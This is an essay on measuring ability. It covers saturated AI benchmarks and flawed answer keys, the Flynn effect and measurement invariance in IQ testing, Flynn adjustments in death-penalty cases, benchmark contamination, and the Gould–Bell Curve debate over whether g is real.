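The last problem is how to grade work that has no answer to check against. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. The same article says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year ago. These statements are consistent only if the bar is lower than being useful, but either way the models are improving.

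### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in the answer key matter most near the ceiling. Suppose 4 of a test's 50 official answers are wrong. A model that solves all 50 problems scores 46. A weaker model that fails those four problems but solves the rest also scores 46, so the stronger model's lead disappears.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *TheoPhysEval*, which uses 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When consulted, the physicists who had supplied those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The problem it missed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and depends partly on wordplay.

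If an answer key is rechecked only when the best model disagrees with it, it could still contain errors that the model shares. That is unlikely to matter much here, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. However, some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the key wasn't entirely independent of the models being tested.

The test can't firmly rank the top two models either. Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the problems, and Astra solved those same 46 plus three more. If the two models were equally good, the same model would win all three of the problems they differ on a quarter of the time. The test separates the weaker models well. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 solved 27 and 21.

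### When there is no older group

Stanley could use the SAT to test twelve-year-olds because 17-year-olds had already taken it. Their results showed which questions were hard and provided a reference for interpreting a twelve-year-old's score of 700. No human group provides such a reference for a model that solves 49 of 50 expert problems.

Unsolved problems are one replacement. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) collects 82 of them from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because other people could check a proposed solution fairly clearly. The checker doesn't have to be as able as the solver. But nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, and if every model fails, the scores can't be used to compare them, just as if every model had succeeded. Publishing a solution also makes the problem unusable for testing later models, because they can learn the solution.

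Another way to measure ability above a test's ceiling is to have the test-takers compete. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago, and people still rank them by having them play one another, which works because the rules decide who won. Models could similarly set each other problems with checkable answers, but this would only rank the models, not show how much the winner could help a physicist.

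Evaluators can also compare how much models cost to run when their scores are close. Astra scored 49 and Opus 5.5 scored 46 on the same 50 problems, but their costs differed more clearly, at $116 for Astra and $240 for Opus 5.5.

None of this helps much with evaluating how well a model chooses research questions or designs experiments. Chandra and colleagues think that current models lack physicists' taste in problems, but admit that they can't quantify this. Evaluators still depend on expert judges for such work, as METR did. Experts can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have thought of themselves, but nobody has established how far a model can surpass its judges before they can no longer do this.

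## The Flynn effect and what rising scores measured

An IQ score compares a person with a norm group, and publishers have often waited 10 to 25 years before testing a new group. When they released a new version of a test, they usually gave both the old and new versions to the same people to check that the results agreed. In the early 1980s James Flynn, a political scientist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, noticed that people scored higher on the older version. He recalls in *Searching for Justice* (1999) that this was true in every test manual.

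Children who averaged 100 on the 1972 norms of Wechsler's test for children averaged 108 on the norms from 1947 and 1948. The same performance earned a higher score against the older sample, so average performance had apparently risen by 8 points in about 25 years.

A journal rejected this evidence as too fragmentary. Flynn then looked for every study in which the same people had taken two or more Wechsler or Stanford-Binet tests, and found 73, with about 7,500 participants. In 1984 he reported that white Americans had gained 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 0.3 a year. An average person in 1978 would have scored 114 on the 1932 norms, higher than 82% of the earlier sample. *The Bell Curve* later named the rise the Flynn effect.

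### Jensen's objections and the conscripts

Arthur Jensen, the psychologist who had reviewed group differences on Raven's matrices, doubted that these were gains in intelligence. The norm groups might have been unrepresentative, and the tests had changed between editions. Children might also be maturing earlier than their parents had. Wechsler's tests include material that schools teach, so better schooling could raise scores. Jensen wanted to see results from adults who had taken an unchanged test with little school content, such as Raven's. Both he and Flynn expected no rise there.

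The armies of the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway and Israel gave a matrices test to nearly every young man, so unrepresentative samples couldn't explain a trend in the scores. In a 1987 paper covering 14 nations, Flynn found the largest gains on these tests. Across the four armies, scores rose by about 6 points a decade from 1952 to 1982, twice the American rate on Wechsler's tests.

### Slower gains, and some losses

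*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost 4 million people. Full-scale IQ rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013. Fluid ability rose by 0.41 points a year and crystallized ability by 0.21. The gains slowed after the mid-1980s, to 0.22 points a year for fluid ability and 0.04 for crystallized ability.

The latest American evidence also points to a slowdown. In *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) compared 186 people's scores on the new version of Wechsler's adult test, normed in 2023, and its predecessor, the WAIS-IV, normed in 2007 and 2008. The gain was 1.2 points a decade instead of the usual 3.

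Chance is a poor explanation for this drop, even with only 186 people. The two versions correlate at 0.92, so if each has a standard deviation of 15, the differences between people's two scores have a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.08), or 6. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.44 points, or about 0.3 points per decade. The 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 points per decade, well below 3. The interval doesn't account for ways the sample was unrepresentative or for any lasting effect of the pandemic.

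Scores have fallen in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. In Norway, scores rose until the mid-1990s and then fell.

Some researchers blamed the falls on a change in who was having children, or on immigration. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) tested this by comparing brothers in the records of Norwegian conscripts. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which parents have more children can't make the younger one score lower. Bratsberg and Rogeberg found both the rise and the fall within families, which means something in the environment caused much of each. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* cites American studies in which the gains appear mainly between families that started at different times. This is compatible with an environmental cause,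 since homes also change over time.

### Had people become that much cleverer?

Taken at face value, the gains lead to absurd conclusions. Flynn describes a Dutch teacher with an IQ of 110 who started work in 1952. She would have been brighter than 75% of her students at first, but brighter than only 25% by 1982. White Americans gained almost 25 points between 1918 and 1995, which puts the average recruit of the First World War at about 75 on modern norms. It is hard to believe that half the US Army fitted Jensen's description of people at that level, who he said were often unsure how many players make up a baseball team, even if they were keen fans.

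Schoolwork didn't improve to match, either. American students' SAT scores fell during the last two decades of the period that Flynn studied in 1984. The gains also differed greatly from one kind of test to another:

| Test | Typical gain in 30 years (IQ points) |
|---|---|
| Similarities (a Wechsler subtest) | about 20 |
| Raven's matrices | about 18 |
| Wechsler and Stanford-Binet totals | 9 to 18 |
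| Purely verbal tests | about 9 |
| Wechsler's Arithmetic, Information and Vocabulary | small or none |

(German-speaking countries are an exception, with substantial gains in vocabulary.)

Flynn wrote in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that either today's children are far brighter than their parents or IQ tests are, at least in some circumstances, not good measures of intelligence.

### Testing for measurement invariance

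Psychologists can check part of this by asking whether the tests had measurement invariance across generations. Spearman's equation needs one more term to compare averages:

xᵢ = tᵢ + aᵢg + sᵢ

Here tᵢ is the expected score on subtest i for a person with g = 0. If the subtest works the same way in both generations, tᵢ and aᵢ stay the same, so the average score can rise only if average g rises. The gain on each subtest must then equal aᵢ times the gain in average g.

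Suppose Similarities has a g loading of 0.8 and Arithmetic 0.7. If a rise in g alone explained a 20-point gain on Similarities, g must have risen by 25 points, and Arithmetic should have gained 17.5 points, but it gained almost nothing. So at least one subtest's relationship to g must have changed, most likely because people now do better on Similarities than people with the same g did in their grandparents' generation.

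This simple version assumes that only one ability matters, so a defender of the tests could reply that fluid ability rose and crystallized ability didn't. In *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant over Time?*, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues (2004) ran a stricter check on five datasets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, allowing for several abilities where a test measured more than one. The Estonian dataset compared schoolchildren from the 1930s and the 1990s on a version of the National Intelligence Tests, which Yerkes and Terman had adapted from the army's tests.

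Invariance failed in all five comparisons. Changes in the underlying abilities couldn't account for the gains on the separate subtests, so the scores don't measure quite the same thing in the two generations, a problem called construct drift. Some abilities may still have risen, because some subtests may have stayed comparable, and a failed invariance check doesn't show how much of the gain was real.

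Falling scores are also hard to interpret. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* cites work that attributes part of Norway's decline to outdated words in the vocabulary test and to people relying on digital tools for arithmetic. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025, finds trends from −0.11 to +0.30 points a year depending on the ability. It also reports that limited invariance restricts the conclusions these trends can support.

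### Four explanations

People spend far more years at school than they did in 1909, but lessons don't seem to have raised the scores directly. If they had, scores on Arithmetic and Vocabulary should have risen most, and they rose least. Gains also appear in children too young for school. Schools could still have taught general problem-solving, but Flynn thinks that would amount to teaching g and would leave the puzzle unsolved.

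The psychologist Richard Lynn attributed a gain of at least 15 IQ points over 50 years to better nutrition. His explanation fits the gains in young children. It also fits the slowdown during the Second World War, when scores rose by about 0.21 points a year, compared with 0.72 between the wars, according to Pietschnig and Voracek. But better nutrition doesn't explain why scores rose so much on the Similarities subtest and so little on Arithmetic.

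Flynn later argued that scores rose because modern life has taught people to sort things into categories and reason about hypothetical cases. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. Test takers get full credit for saying that both are mammals. This explains why scores on Similarities and matrices rose most, and why measurement invariance failed. However, Flynn developed the explanation after seeing the pattern, and nobody can now test the habits of people in 1900.

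Familiarity with tests can explain only part of the rise in scores. People who have taken many tests pace themselves better and guess when they are unsure, but studies that adjusted for such changes in behavior still found substantial gains.

Raven's scores were rising before television, which counts against a popular fifth explanation, video games and computers. *IQ on the Rise* also found gains in a rural part of Kenya between 1984 and 1998, again largest on Raven's. Pietschnig and Voracek favour "life history speed", roughly the idea that people in safer conditions mature more slowly and invest more in learning. They reached this view by comparing each theory's predictions with the pattern of gains, which is weaker evidence than a direct test.

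Habits of abstract thinking seem to best explain why scores rose more on some subtests than on others, and many people probably acquired those habits through schooling. Nutrition probably helped too, especially early in the century. If this explanation is right, people did get better at something useful, but it was much narrower than "intelligence" suggests.

### Old norms and the death penalty

Old norms raise everybody's score, so someone using a test to rank applicants can ignore them, but they matter a great deal when a decision depends on a fixed cut-off. After the 8-point gain of 1947 to 1972, only about 0.6% of American children would have scored below 70 on the old norms, instead of the intended 2.3%.

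In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains that the Court left the definition to the states but cited medical criteria: intellectual functioning well below average, serious limitations in everyday skills, and onset before 18. States often define the first as an IQ of 70 or below. Since 2014, courts have had to treat a score as a range that allows for measurement error.

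The allowance for random error doesn't correct for old norms, because random error can raise or lower a score, while old norms only raise it. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities therefore recommends subtracting 0.3 points from a score for each year since the publisher collected the norms.

An Alabama case shows how much can depend on that figure. According to *Review of IQ Scores Remains Part of Alabama's Standard*, a prisoner named Ferguson scored 77 on the WAIS-IV. After adjustments for the Flynn effect and measurement error, the range was 69.4 to 78.4, which includes 70. The middle of that range is about 3 points below 77, which is what the usual rate implies for norms about ten years old. The range would have started at about 73 without the Flynn adjustment, and at about 71 with the rate of 1.2 points a decade that Winter and colleagues found, so it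 would have excluded 70 in both cases.

Experts disagree about whether to adjust IQ scores for the Flynn effect. Hagan, Drogin and Guilmette (2008) argued that adjusting scores isn't standard practice. A reply, *Looking to science rather than convention in adjusting IQ scores*, called this their own recommendation rather than an established standard. *Standard of practice and Flynn Effect testimony in death penalty cases* argues that reporting unadjusted scores may violate the profession's *Standards*. Flynn (2009), in *The WAIS-III and WAIS-IV*, says nobody knows the exact rate at which scores rise, but leaving them inflated is the worst option.

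Flynn is right about older tests, where the evidence for a rate near 0.3 points a year is strong. The court doesn't need to know what the gains mean, because "below average" compares a person with other people alive now. Current norms are therefore the right ones whether or not earlier generations were less intelligent. The case is weaker for the WAIS-IV, and it is unclear whether average gains apply to scores near 70. Winter and colleagues cite one study in which the Flynn effect appeared only among children in the low IQ range, and another, of more than 10,000 adolescents on a matrices test, in which scores below 70 fell by 4.9 points a decade.

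Courts are divided too. In *Byron Black v. Wayne Carpenter* (2017), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided against adjusting scores for the Flynn effect. The chief judge declined to join that part of the opinion, and *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals rules against Flynn effect adjustment* (2017) reports the decision with disapproval. Black's childhood scores would have stayed above 70 even with the adjustment, so the court did not need to decide the question.

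In May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed *Hamm v. Smith* without a ruling, leaving open how courts should combine several IQ scores. The prisoner had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, suggested taking the median or calculating a composite. Both reduce random error, but if all the scores come from old norms, the combined figure is still too high. Alito also wrote, in a part that only one other justice joined, that there is "no reason why" an IQ score would overestimate someone's intelligence. He was discussing problems such as anxiety or lack of sleep during the test, but old norms do cause overestimates.

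Oklahoma's rule is especially sensitive to aging norms. Under state law, as the Tenth Circuit described it in *Fuston v. Quick* (2026), a single score above 75 rules out a finding of intellectual disability, even if other scores are lower. If scores rise by 0.3 points a year, a person who would score 75 on new norms will score 76 once the norms are a little over three years old.

### Fresh copies of AI benchmarks

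A benchmark score can rise because models have seen the questions. New norms would not fix this, because the questions no longer measure the ability they were written to test. The equivalent of Flynn's comparison is to write a new version of the benchmark and give both versions to the same models.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write roughly 1,200 new problems to match those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time scored almost as well as before. With tests of this size, chance could explain a gap of up to about 3 points, but not 8. Models that were better at reproducing GSM8K's problems tended to drop more, which suggests memorisation.

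A drop isn't always evidence of contamination, though. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the image-recognition benchmark's test set as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If developers had only tuned their models to the old images, the improvements should have been smaller on the new set. The new images were probably slightly harder. A drop that is much larger for some models than for others is stronger evidence of contamination.

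Fresh questions also can't detect training aimed at the type of test. A model trained on millions of newly written school problems will get similar scores on GSM8K and on Zhang's copy. Such training is closer to the Flynn effect than leaked questions are, because people who had learned to classify things would do well on any new Similarities item. The model has gained a real skill, and it is fair to say that it solves school problems better, but the claim that it *reasons* better requires gains on other kinds of problem too. One difference from the Flynn effect is that AI developers know which benchmarks their customers look at, whereas no one set out to raise a whole population's Raven's scores.

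Evaluators can also look for differential item functioning between older and newer models. If newer models do unusually well on a question compared with older models that have the same total score, the question may have leaked. This check misses a leak of the whole benchmark.

### An index whose parts change

A composite score can drift even if no question leaks. The WAIS-5 calculates full-scale IQ from seven subtests, whereas the WAIS-IV used ten. The score is still called full-scale IQ, and the two versions rank people in much the same order (the correlation is 0.92).

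The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis has changed more. Its methodology page lists nine current evaluations and 14 "legacy" ones. The company still describes the index as covering "reasoning, knowledge, math, and programming", but both of the old mathematics tests, MATH-500 and AIME 2025, are now legacy. None of the nine current evaluations is mainly a mathematics test, though some of the physics and general questions need mathematics. Several evaluations have also kept their names while their contents changed, such as Terminal-Bench, which went from version 2.1 to 4.0.

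The index now also rewards some things it didn't before. One office-work test, worth 15% of the total, rates models by comparing them head to head, so part of a model's score depends on its competitors, as an IQ depends on the norm group. Another 5% depends on how rarely a model makes up answers. In a test of automating office software, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks a safety rule while doing it.

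Suppose an index averages mathematics and coding, and its publisher then replaces mathematics with office work:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Office work | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 40 | 77.5 | 50 |
| Model B | 80 | 65 | 60 | 72.5 | 62.5 |

Both models seem to have become worse, and B has overtaken A, although neither model has changed.

Artificial Analysis still has good reasons to replace tests that are saturated or may have leaked. Private tests now make up 60% of the index by weight, which lowers the risk of contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to look for faulty questions.

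Test publishers handle the break between versions by giving both versions to the same people. An AI index publisher can do the same more cheaply by running a few dozen models on the old and new versions, then reporting how much the average score changes and how closely the two rankings agree. Someone choosing between this month's models needs only the current version, but plotting progress since 2024 requires either a series linked through those shared models or a separate long-running index like the one Raschka used.

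## Gould, The Bell Curve and the 1996 task force on whether g is real

Flynn's gains were awkward for anyone who thought that IQ tests measure one fixed ability. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist at Harvard, had attacked that idea in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), three years before Flynn published the gains. Gould accused psychologists of reifying the general factor, g, by treating a statistical summary as if it were a real thing that causes the scores.

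### Gould's argument

Gould had used factor analysis on fossils and thought its mathematics was sound. His objection was to what psychologists concluded from it:

1. Scores on nearly all mental tests correlate positively.
2. Factor analysis condenses these correlations into a few axes, and g is the axis through the middle of all the tests.
3. A correlation doesn't reveal its own cause. People might do well on most tests because they were born clever, or because they had good schools, enough food and books at home. Either would produce the same g.
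4. A researcher can rotate the axes. The general factor then disappears, separate verbal, numerical and spatial factors take its place, and no information is lost.
5. Since g appears in some equally good descriptions and not in others, it has no claim to be a real thing in the head.
6. Ranking people by a single number and calling the rank inborn therefore has no scientific basis.

Step 3 is right, and it is enough to show that inborn rank can't be inferred from g alone. Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because evidence that fits two explanations equally well neither proves nor rules out either one. Decades earlier, Thomson had drawn the more careful conclusion that the mathematics left the question open.

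### The replies of Jensen and Carroll

Jensen reviewed Gould's book in 1982. According to Quillette's *The Mismeasurements of Stephen Jay Gould* (2019), a hostile essay, he complained that Gould had misrepresented him and attacked positions that no intelligence researcher held. He also calculated that 71% of the book's references dated from before 1950. That is a fair complaint about a book that people read as a guide to modern testing, but much less fair about a history.

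Carroll gave the fullest answer on factor analysis in *Reflections on Stephen Jay Gould's The Mismeasure of Man* (1995). If the rotated axes are allowed to correlate, g remains in the correlations between them. Gould knew this, but called the resulting "second-order" g weak and wrote that it rarely explains more than a small percentage of the information in a set of tests. Carroll estimated that it typically accounts for about half of the variance a test shares with others. If shared variance is 60% of the total, g accounts for 30% of the total.

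Gould also said that second-order g only restates the fact that mental tests correlate positively. This seems mostly right, but the correlations still need an explanation, because it isn't mathematically necessary that people who are good at vocabulary are also good at picturing folded paper.

Carroll denied that factors are things. He compared them to abstractions such as mass and gravity, which help explain what people observe, and said any claim about what causes a factor is a hypothesis for later research. But psychologists treated g as a thing more often than he admitted. Spearman did, and Carroll himself wrote in 1993 that an underlying ability, rather than knowledge of particular items, matters for success in business administration.

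A further reply is that g recurs whichever tests people take. Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues (2004) gave 436 adults three different sets of tests and found that the three general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. In a second study with five sets, the correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving Cattell's culture-fair test, which fell as low as 0.77. That test has only four similar kinds of puzzle, which fits Carroll's warning that a good measure of g needs varied tasks. So g isn't an accident of one test publisher's choices, but Thomson's theory predicts the same result, because any large and varied set of tests would draw on most of the mind's small elements.

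Defenders of g also point out that it correlates with outcomes outside the tests, such as school grades. These correlations make g useful, but they don't settle whether it is real. A credit score, for example, predicts who will repay a loan without measuring any single trait in the borrower's mind.

Gould was right to warn about causes but wrong to claim that g vanishes or is weak. Carroll and Jensen were right that g is a large and stable summary of test scores, but they didn't establish that it is a single ability.

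Critics have also disputed Gould's history. Samuel Morton, a nineteenth-century doctor, measured the skulls of different racial groups. Scientific American's *Defending Stephen Jay Gould's Crusade against Biological Determinism* describes how Gould reanalysed Morton's figures and suggested that racial bias had distorted them, probably without Morton noticing. In 2011 anthropologists remeasured nearly half of the skulls and found Morton's measurements mostly accurate. This is a reason to check Gould's historical claims, but it has no bearing on factor analysis.

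### What The Bell Curve added

In 1994 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, which spent 14 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list. Much of the book used a survey of more than 12,000 young Americans who had taken the military's entrance test, a descendant of Army Alpha. Herrnstein and Murray usually found that test scores predicted poverty, dropping out of school and similar outcomes better than parents' social status did.

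Gould objected in his review that *The Bell Curve* simply declared g to be "a real property in the head" and hardly discussed the factor analysis behind it. The criticism was fair, but the book's survey results didn't depend on g being real, just as a bank can make forecasts from credit scores without settling what the scores measure.

Two of the book's other claims needed much more evidence. One was that education and other programmes can do little to raise IQ. The other was about the causes of the gap of about 15 points between the average scores of Black and white Americans. *Intelligence: New Findings and Theoretical Developments* (Nisbett, Aronson and colleagues, 2012) summarises the book as saying that the gap is probably at least partly genetic, and perhaps largely so. Herrnstein and Murray were more cautious in the book itself. They thought it highly likely that both genes and environment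 played some part, and took no position on the mix.

High heritability within each group can't show that a gap between groups is genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in 1970. Suppose a farmer sows two fields from the same bag of mixed seed, one with uniformly good soil and the other with uniformly poor soil. All the differences in plant height within each field are genetic, but the difference between the two fields' average heights is entirely due to the soil.

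Herrnstein and Murray knew this argument and answered it with a calculation. If 60% of the variation in IQ is genetic, the environment accounts for 40%, and a change of one standard deviation in environment moves IQ by √0.4, or 0.63, standard deviations. For environment to explain the whole gap of one standard deviation, the average environments of the two groups would have to differ by 1/0.63, or 1.58, standard deviations. They thought a difference that large was implausible.

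The best reply is the 14-point gain that Flynn found among white Americans. By the same calculation, the average environment must have improved by about 1.5 standard deviations in 46 years, since genes can't have changed that much so quickly. The tests didn't measure quite the same thing in both generations, so the two gaps may have different causes, but differences in environment can clearly produce a gap this large.

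### The competing statements

In December 1994 the *Wall Street Journal* printed "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement written by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson and signed by 52 professors, including Jensen, Carroll, Paul Meehl and Julian Stanley. The statement said that intelligence tests measure a general ability well, that they aren't biased against Black Americans, and that heredity explains more of the differences between individuals than environment does. It said there was no definitive answer about what causes the gaps between groups.

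Gottfredson had invited 131 researchers to sign the statement. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined, but only seven of them said it didn't represent the mainstream. This suggests wide agreement among the people she asked, though she had chosen them herself.

A working group on the ethics of the Human Genome Project published an opposing statement in *Science* in 1996. It accused Herrnstein and Murray of misrepresenting what geneticists knew and of using genetics to support social policies that don't follow from it. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a trait can be highly heritable, as the first statement said intelligence is, and still respond to changes in policy. For example, short sight is heritable, but glasses correct it.

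### What the task force called known and unknown

The American Psychological Association wanted a report that all sides could use. It appointed eleven psychologists under Ulric Neisser, three of whom (Thomas Bouchard, John Loehlin and Robert Perloff) had signed Gottfredson's statement. Others, such as Stephen Ceci, were critics of the whole approach. The group agreed on every part of its report, *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns* (Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, 1996), and recommended only "further research and calmer debate".

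| Subject | Known in 1996 | Unknown in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Scores are fairly stable and correlate at about 0.5 with school grades | How to measure practical sense, creativity and other abilities that the tests miss |
| Genes | Heritability is about 0.45 in childhood and 0.75 by late adolescence | How genes affect scores, and why heritability rises with age |
| Environment | Going to school raises scores | Which features of schools and homes matter, and how much nutrition does |
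| Rising scores | Averages had risen by about 3 points a decade | Why, and what the gains mean |
| Black–white gap | About 15 points, and possibly shrinking | The cause |

The task force found no adequate explanation for the gap. Neither obvious bias in the tests nor differences in income and social status alone accounted for it. Explanations based on culture and on Black Americans' caste-like position in society had little direct support, and a genetic explanation had none. Herrnstein and Murray therefore had no good basis for calling a genetic contribution highly likely, though the lack of evidence didn't rule one out.

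Neisser and colleagues also left open Gould's question of whether g is real. They listed four accounts of g that researchers then held: a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy, an ability to reason abstractly, and the speed of processing in the nervous system. Two dozen theorists had recently been asked to define intelligence, and each gave a different definition. According to the report, even critics of the tests accepted that scores are stable and predict school achievement, but they objected that the tests leave out too much.

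One study they cited found that expert gamblers on harness races combined as many as seven variables in their heads, and that their skill didn't correlate with IQ. It had only 30 participants, 14 of them experts, so it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3. There is more persuasive evidence that Brazilian street children who had failed mathematics at school could do sums while selling goods. This shows directly that a school-like test can miss a skill someone has, and it doesn't depend on finding no correlation.

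### The 2012 update

Nisbett and colleagues gave the environment a larger role than the task force had. They reported that children adopted from working-class into middle-class homes gained 12 to 18 IQ points. They also found that the Black–white gap had shrunk by 0.33 standard deviations, or about 5 points, which would leave a gap of about 10. Jensen and the psychologist Philippe Rushton had argued that an earlier version of this finding rested on a selective choice of tests. If the narrowing is real, it is too fast to be genetic, but it doesn't establish what causes the rest of the gap.

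The update also explains why the heritability of IQ isn't a fixed number. If every child had the same upbringing, all differences in IQ would be genetic, and heritability would be 1. In one American study of twins, genes explained almost none of the variation in IQ among the poorest families and almost all of it among the best off. Attempts to repeat this had mixed results, and a British study of four-year-olds found the opposite pattern.

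The update's conclusion in 2012 that researchers had found almost no genetic variants consistently linked to normal differences in IQ is now out of date. A 2018 study of about 270,000 people found 205 regions of the genome with such links, although together they predicted only about 5% of the variation in other samples. Like heritability, these links within a population can't explain a gap between populations.

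Nisbett and colleagues doubted that g differs from IQ in any important way, and thought that at least two dimensions, fluid and crystallized ability, describe intelligence better than one. They still took their working definition of intelligence from Gottfredson. The two sides could share a definition because it describes what intelligent people can do, such as reason, plan and learn quickly, but not what enables them to do it.

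### Akbay's charge of circularity

Carroll's comparison of g with mass has a weakness. Physicists can measure mass in two independent ways, by weighing an object or by pushing it and seeing how fast it speeds up. The philosopher Gökhan Akbay doubts that intelligence researchers have similarly independent ways to measure g. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay doesn't object to reification itself, but thinks anyone who treats a factor as real must find several independent ways to detect it.

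Akbay accepts that every young science has to pull itself up by its bootstraps. Physicists did it with thermometers, using rough instruments to improve the theory of heat and the theory to improve the instruments. According to Akbay, intelligence testers went round in a circle instead:

- Binet checked his scale against teachers' judgements, although he had built it because such judgements were unreliable.
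- Terman and Merrill picked items that produced a bell curve. They admitted that they had to assume the shape of the distribution before they could make a scale with equal units.
- They then judged the 1937 Stanford-Binet partly by how well it agreed with the 1916 version.
- Wechsler criticised this way of validating a test, and used it himself.
- Later researchers extracted factors from the tests, and judged new tests by how well they measured those factors.

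Akbay sees the same pattern in brain research. Richard Haier and Rex Jung's 2007 theory traces differences in g to a network of regions in the parietal and frontal lobes. It relies on brain scans, but researchers decide which brain features matter by checking which ones correlate with IQ. The results are also inconsistent. People with high scores showed less brain activity than others on some tasks and more on harder ones, and people with the same IQ can have quite different brains. Akbay still thinks this research can progress if it studies how the brain solves problems instead of looking for correlates of g.

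Defenders can answer that some of the evidence is not circular. Nobody designed reaction-time tasks to agree with IQ tests, yet four-choice reaction time correlated at about 0.5 with reasoning in the Glasgow study. Death is an even more independent outcome, because no test maker chose items to predict it. Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary (2001) traced 2,230 people from Aberdeen who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 in 1932. A person who had scored 15 points lower than another was about a fifth less likely to be alive at 76, though poverty may have contributed to both the low scores and the early deaths.

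The Flynn effect is evidence for both sides. The tests produced a result that nobody had built into them, which couldn't happen if they were entirely circular. But the evidence was in the publishers' manuals for years before someone outside the field, the political scientist James Flynn, noticed it. Akbay's charge therefore seems too strong as a claim about the scores, which do track something outside the tests. It is more convincing as a claim about theory, because researchers still can't explain in any detail how a high level of g would help someone solve a particular problem.

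### Should model scores be called intelligence?

AI companies and journalists often call a high average on benchmarks "intelligence", and one well-known average is called the Intelligence Index. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping the word from evaluation. It identifies three assumptions behind the word: generality, that a system should do well on many tasks; stability, that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability; and realism, that a property called intelligence produces the scores. It proposes keeping only generality and scoring a model by its average performance over the range of tasks it may face.

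Their argument is close to Thomson's. If overlapping demands can explain why scores on different tasks rise together, evaluators don't need to assume a hidden ability as well. They are right that anyone can calculate an average without believing in one. Their case against realism is weaker. They imagine an engineer who builds a robot for handball, badminton and polo by giving it one "athletic intelligence", written as a list of numbers. They conclude that no finite list could serve all three sports, but a list of three numbers, one for each sport, would.

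Dhar and colleagues also object that scores on ARC's puzzles don't match the rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. The mismatch doesn't show which measure is flawed, since voters may prefer a friendly answer to a clever one.

Their formula for generality also has a problem. It is 1/S, where

S² = ∫(h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the model solves, and h̄ is the average difficulty of its successes. Suppose one model solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 4. S² is 2³/12 for the first and 4³/12 for the second, so their generality scores are 1.22 and 0.43. The second model counts as less general even though it solves everything the first does and more. A measure of how sharply success falls off at a model's limit would avoid this problem.

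The paper also claims that the error from testing a model on n tasks with m questions each shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But its proof includes a separate error term for the choice of tasks, which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If a model's success rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from task to task, an average over ten tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, however many questions each task contains. Anyone who wants to measure generality should therefore add new kinds of task before more questions of the same kind.

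In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) wants to keep the word "intelligence" and define it better. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen judges a definition by whether it is close to ordinary usage, exact, simple and useful for science, rather than by whether it is true. Zoologists similarly gave up some closeness to ordinary usage for a more useful category when they stopped counting whales as fish. Chen rejects five candidate definitions, including IQ scores, and finds a sixth, predictive ability, incomplete. Chen instead proposes that intelligence is the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. The word would then have the same meaning for people and machines.

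Even with a shared definition of intelligence, putting a person and a machine on the same scale requires choosing what both must predict. The choice matters because a model that predicts protein shapes well may be poor at predicting how a customer will react. The benefit of a correct prediction also depends on resources, since a rich investor gains more from the same forecast than a poor investor does.

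For most evaluations, "average score on these nine tests" is more informative than "intelligence", and it makes no claim about a hidden cause. Ilić and Gignac made a similar choice when they called models' scores "achievement". The word "intelligence" can mislead customers and officials into expecting a model to also do well at work nobody has tested. The stakes differ from those in Gould's book, because a model loses nothing by being called unintelligent.

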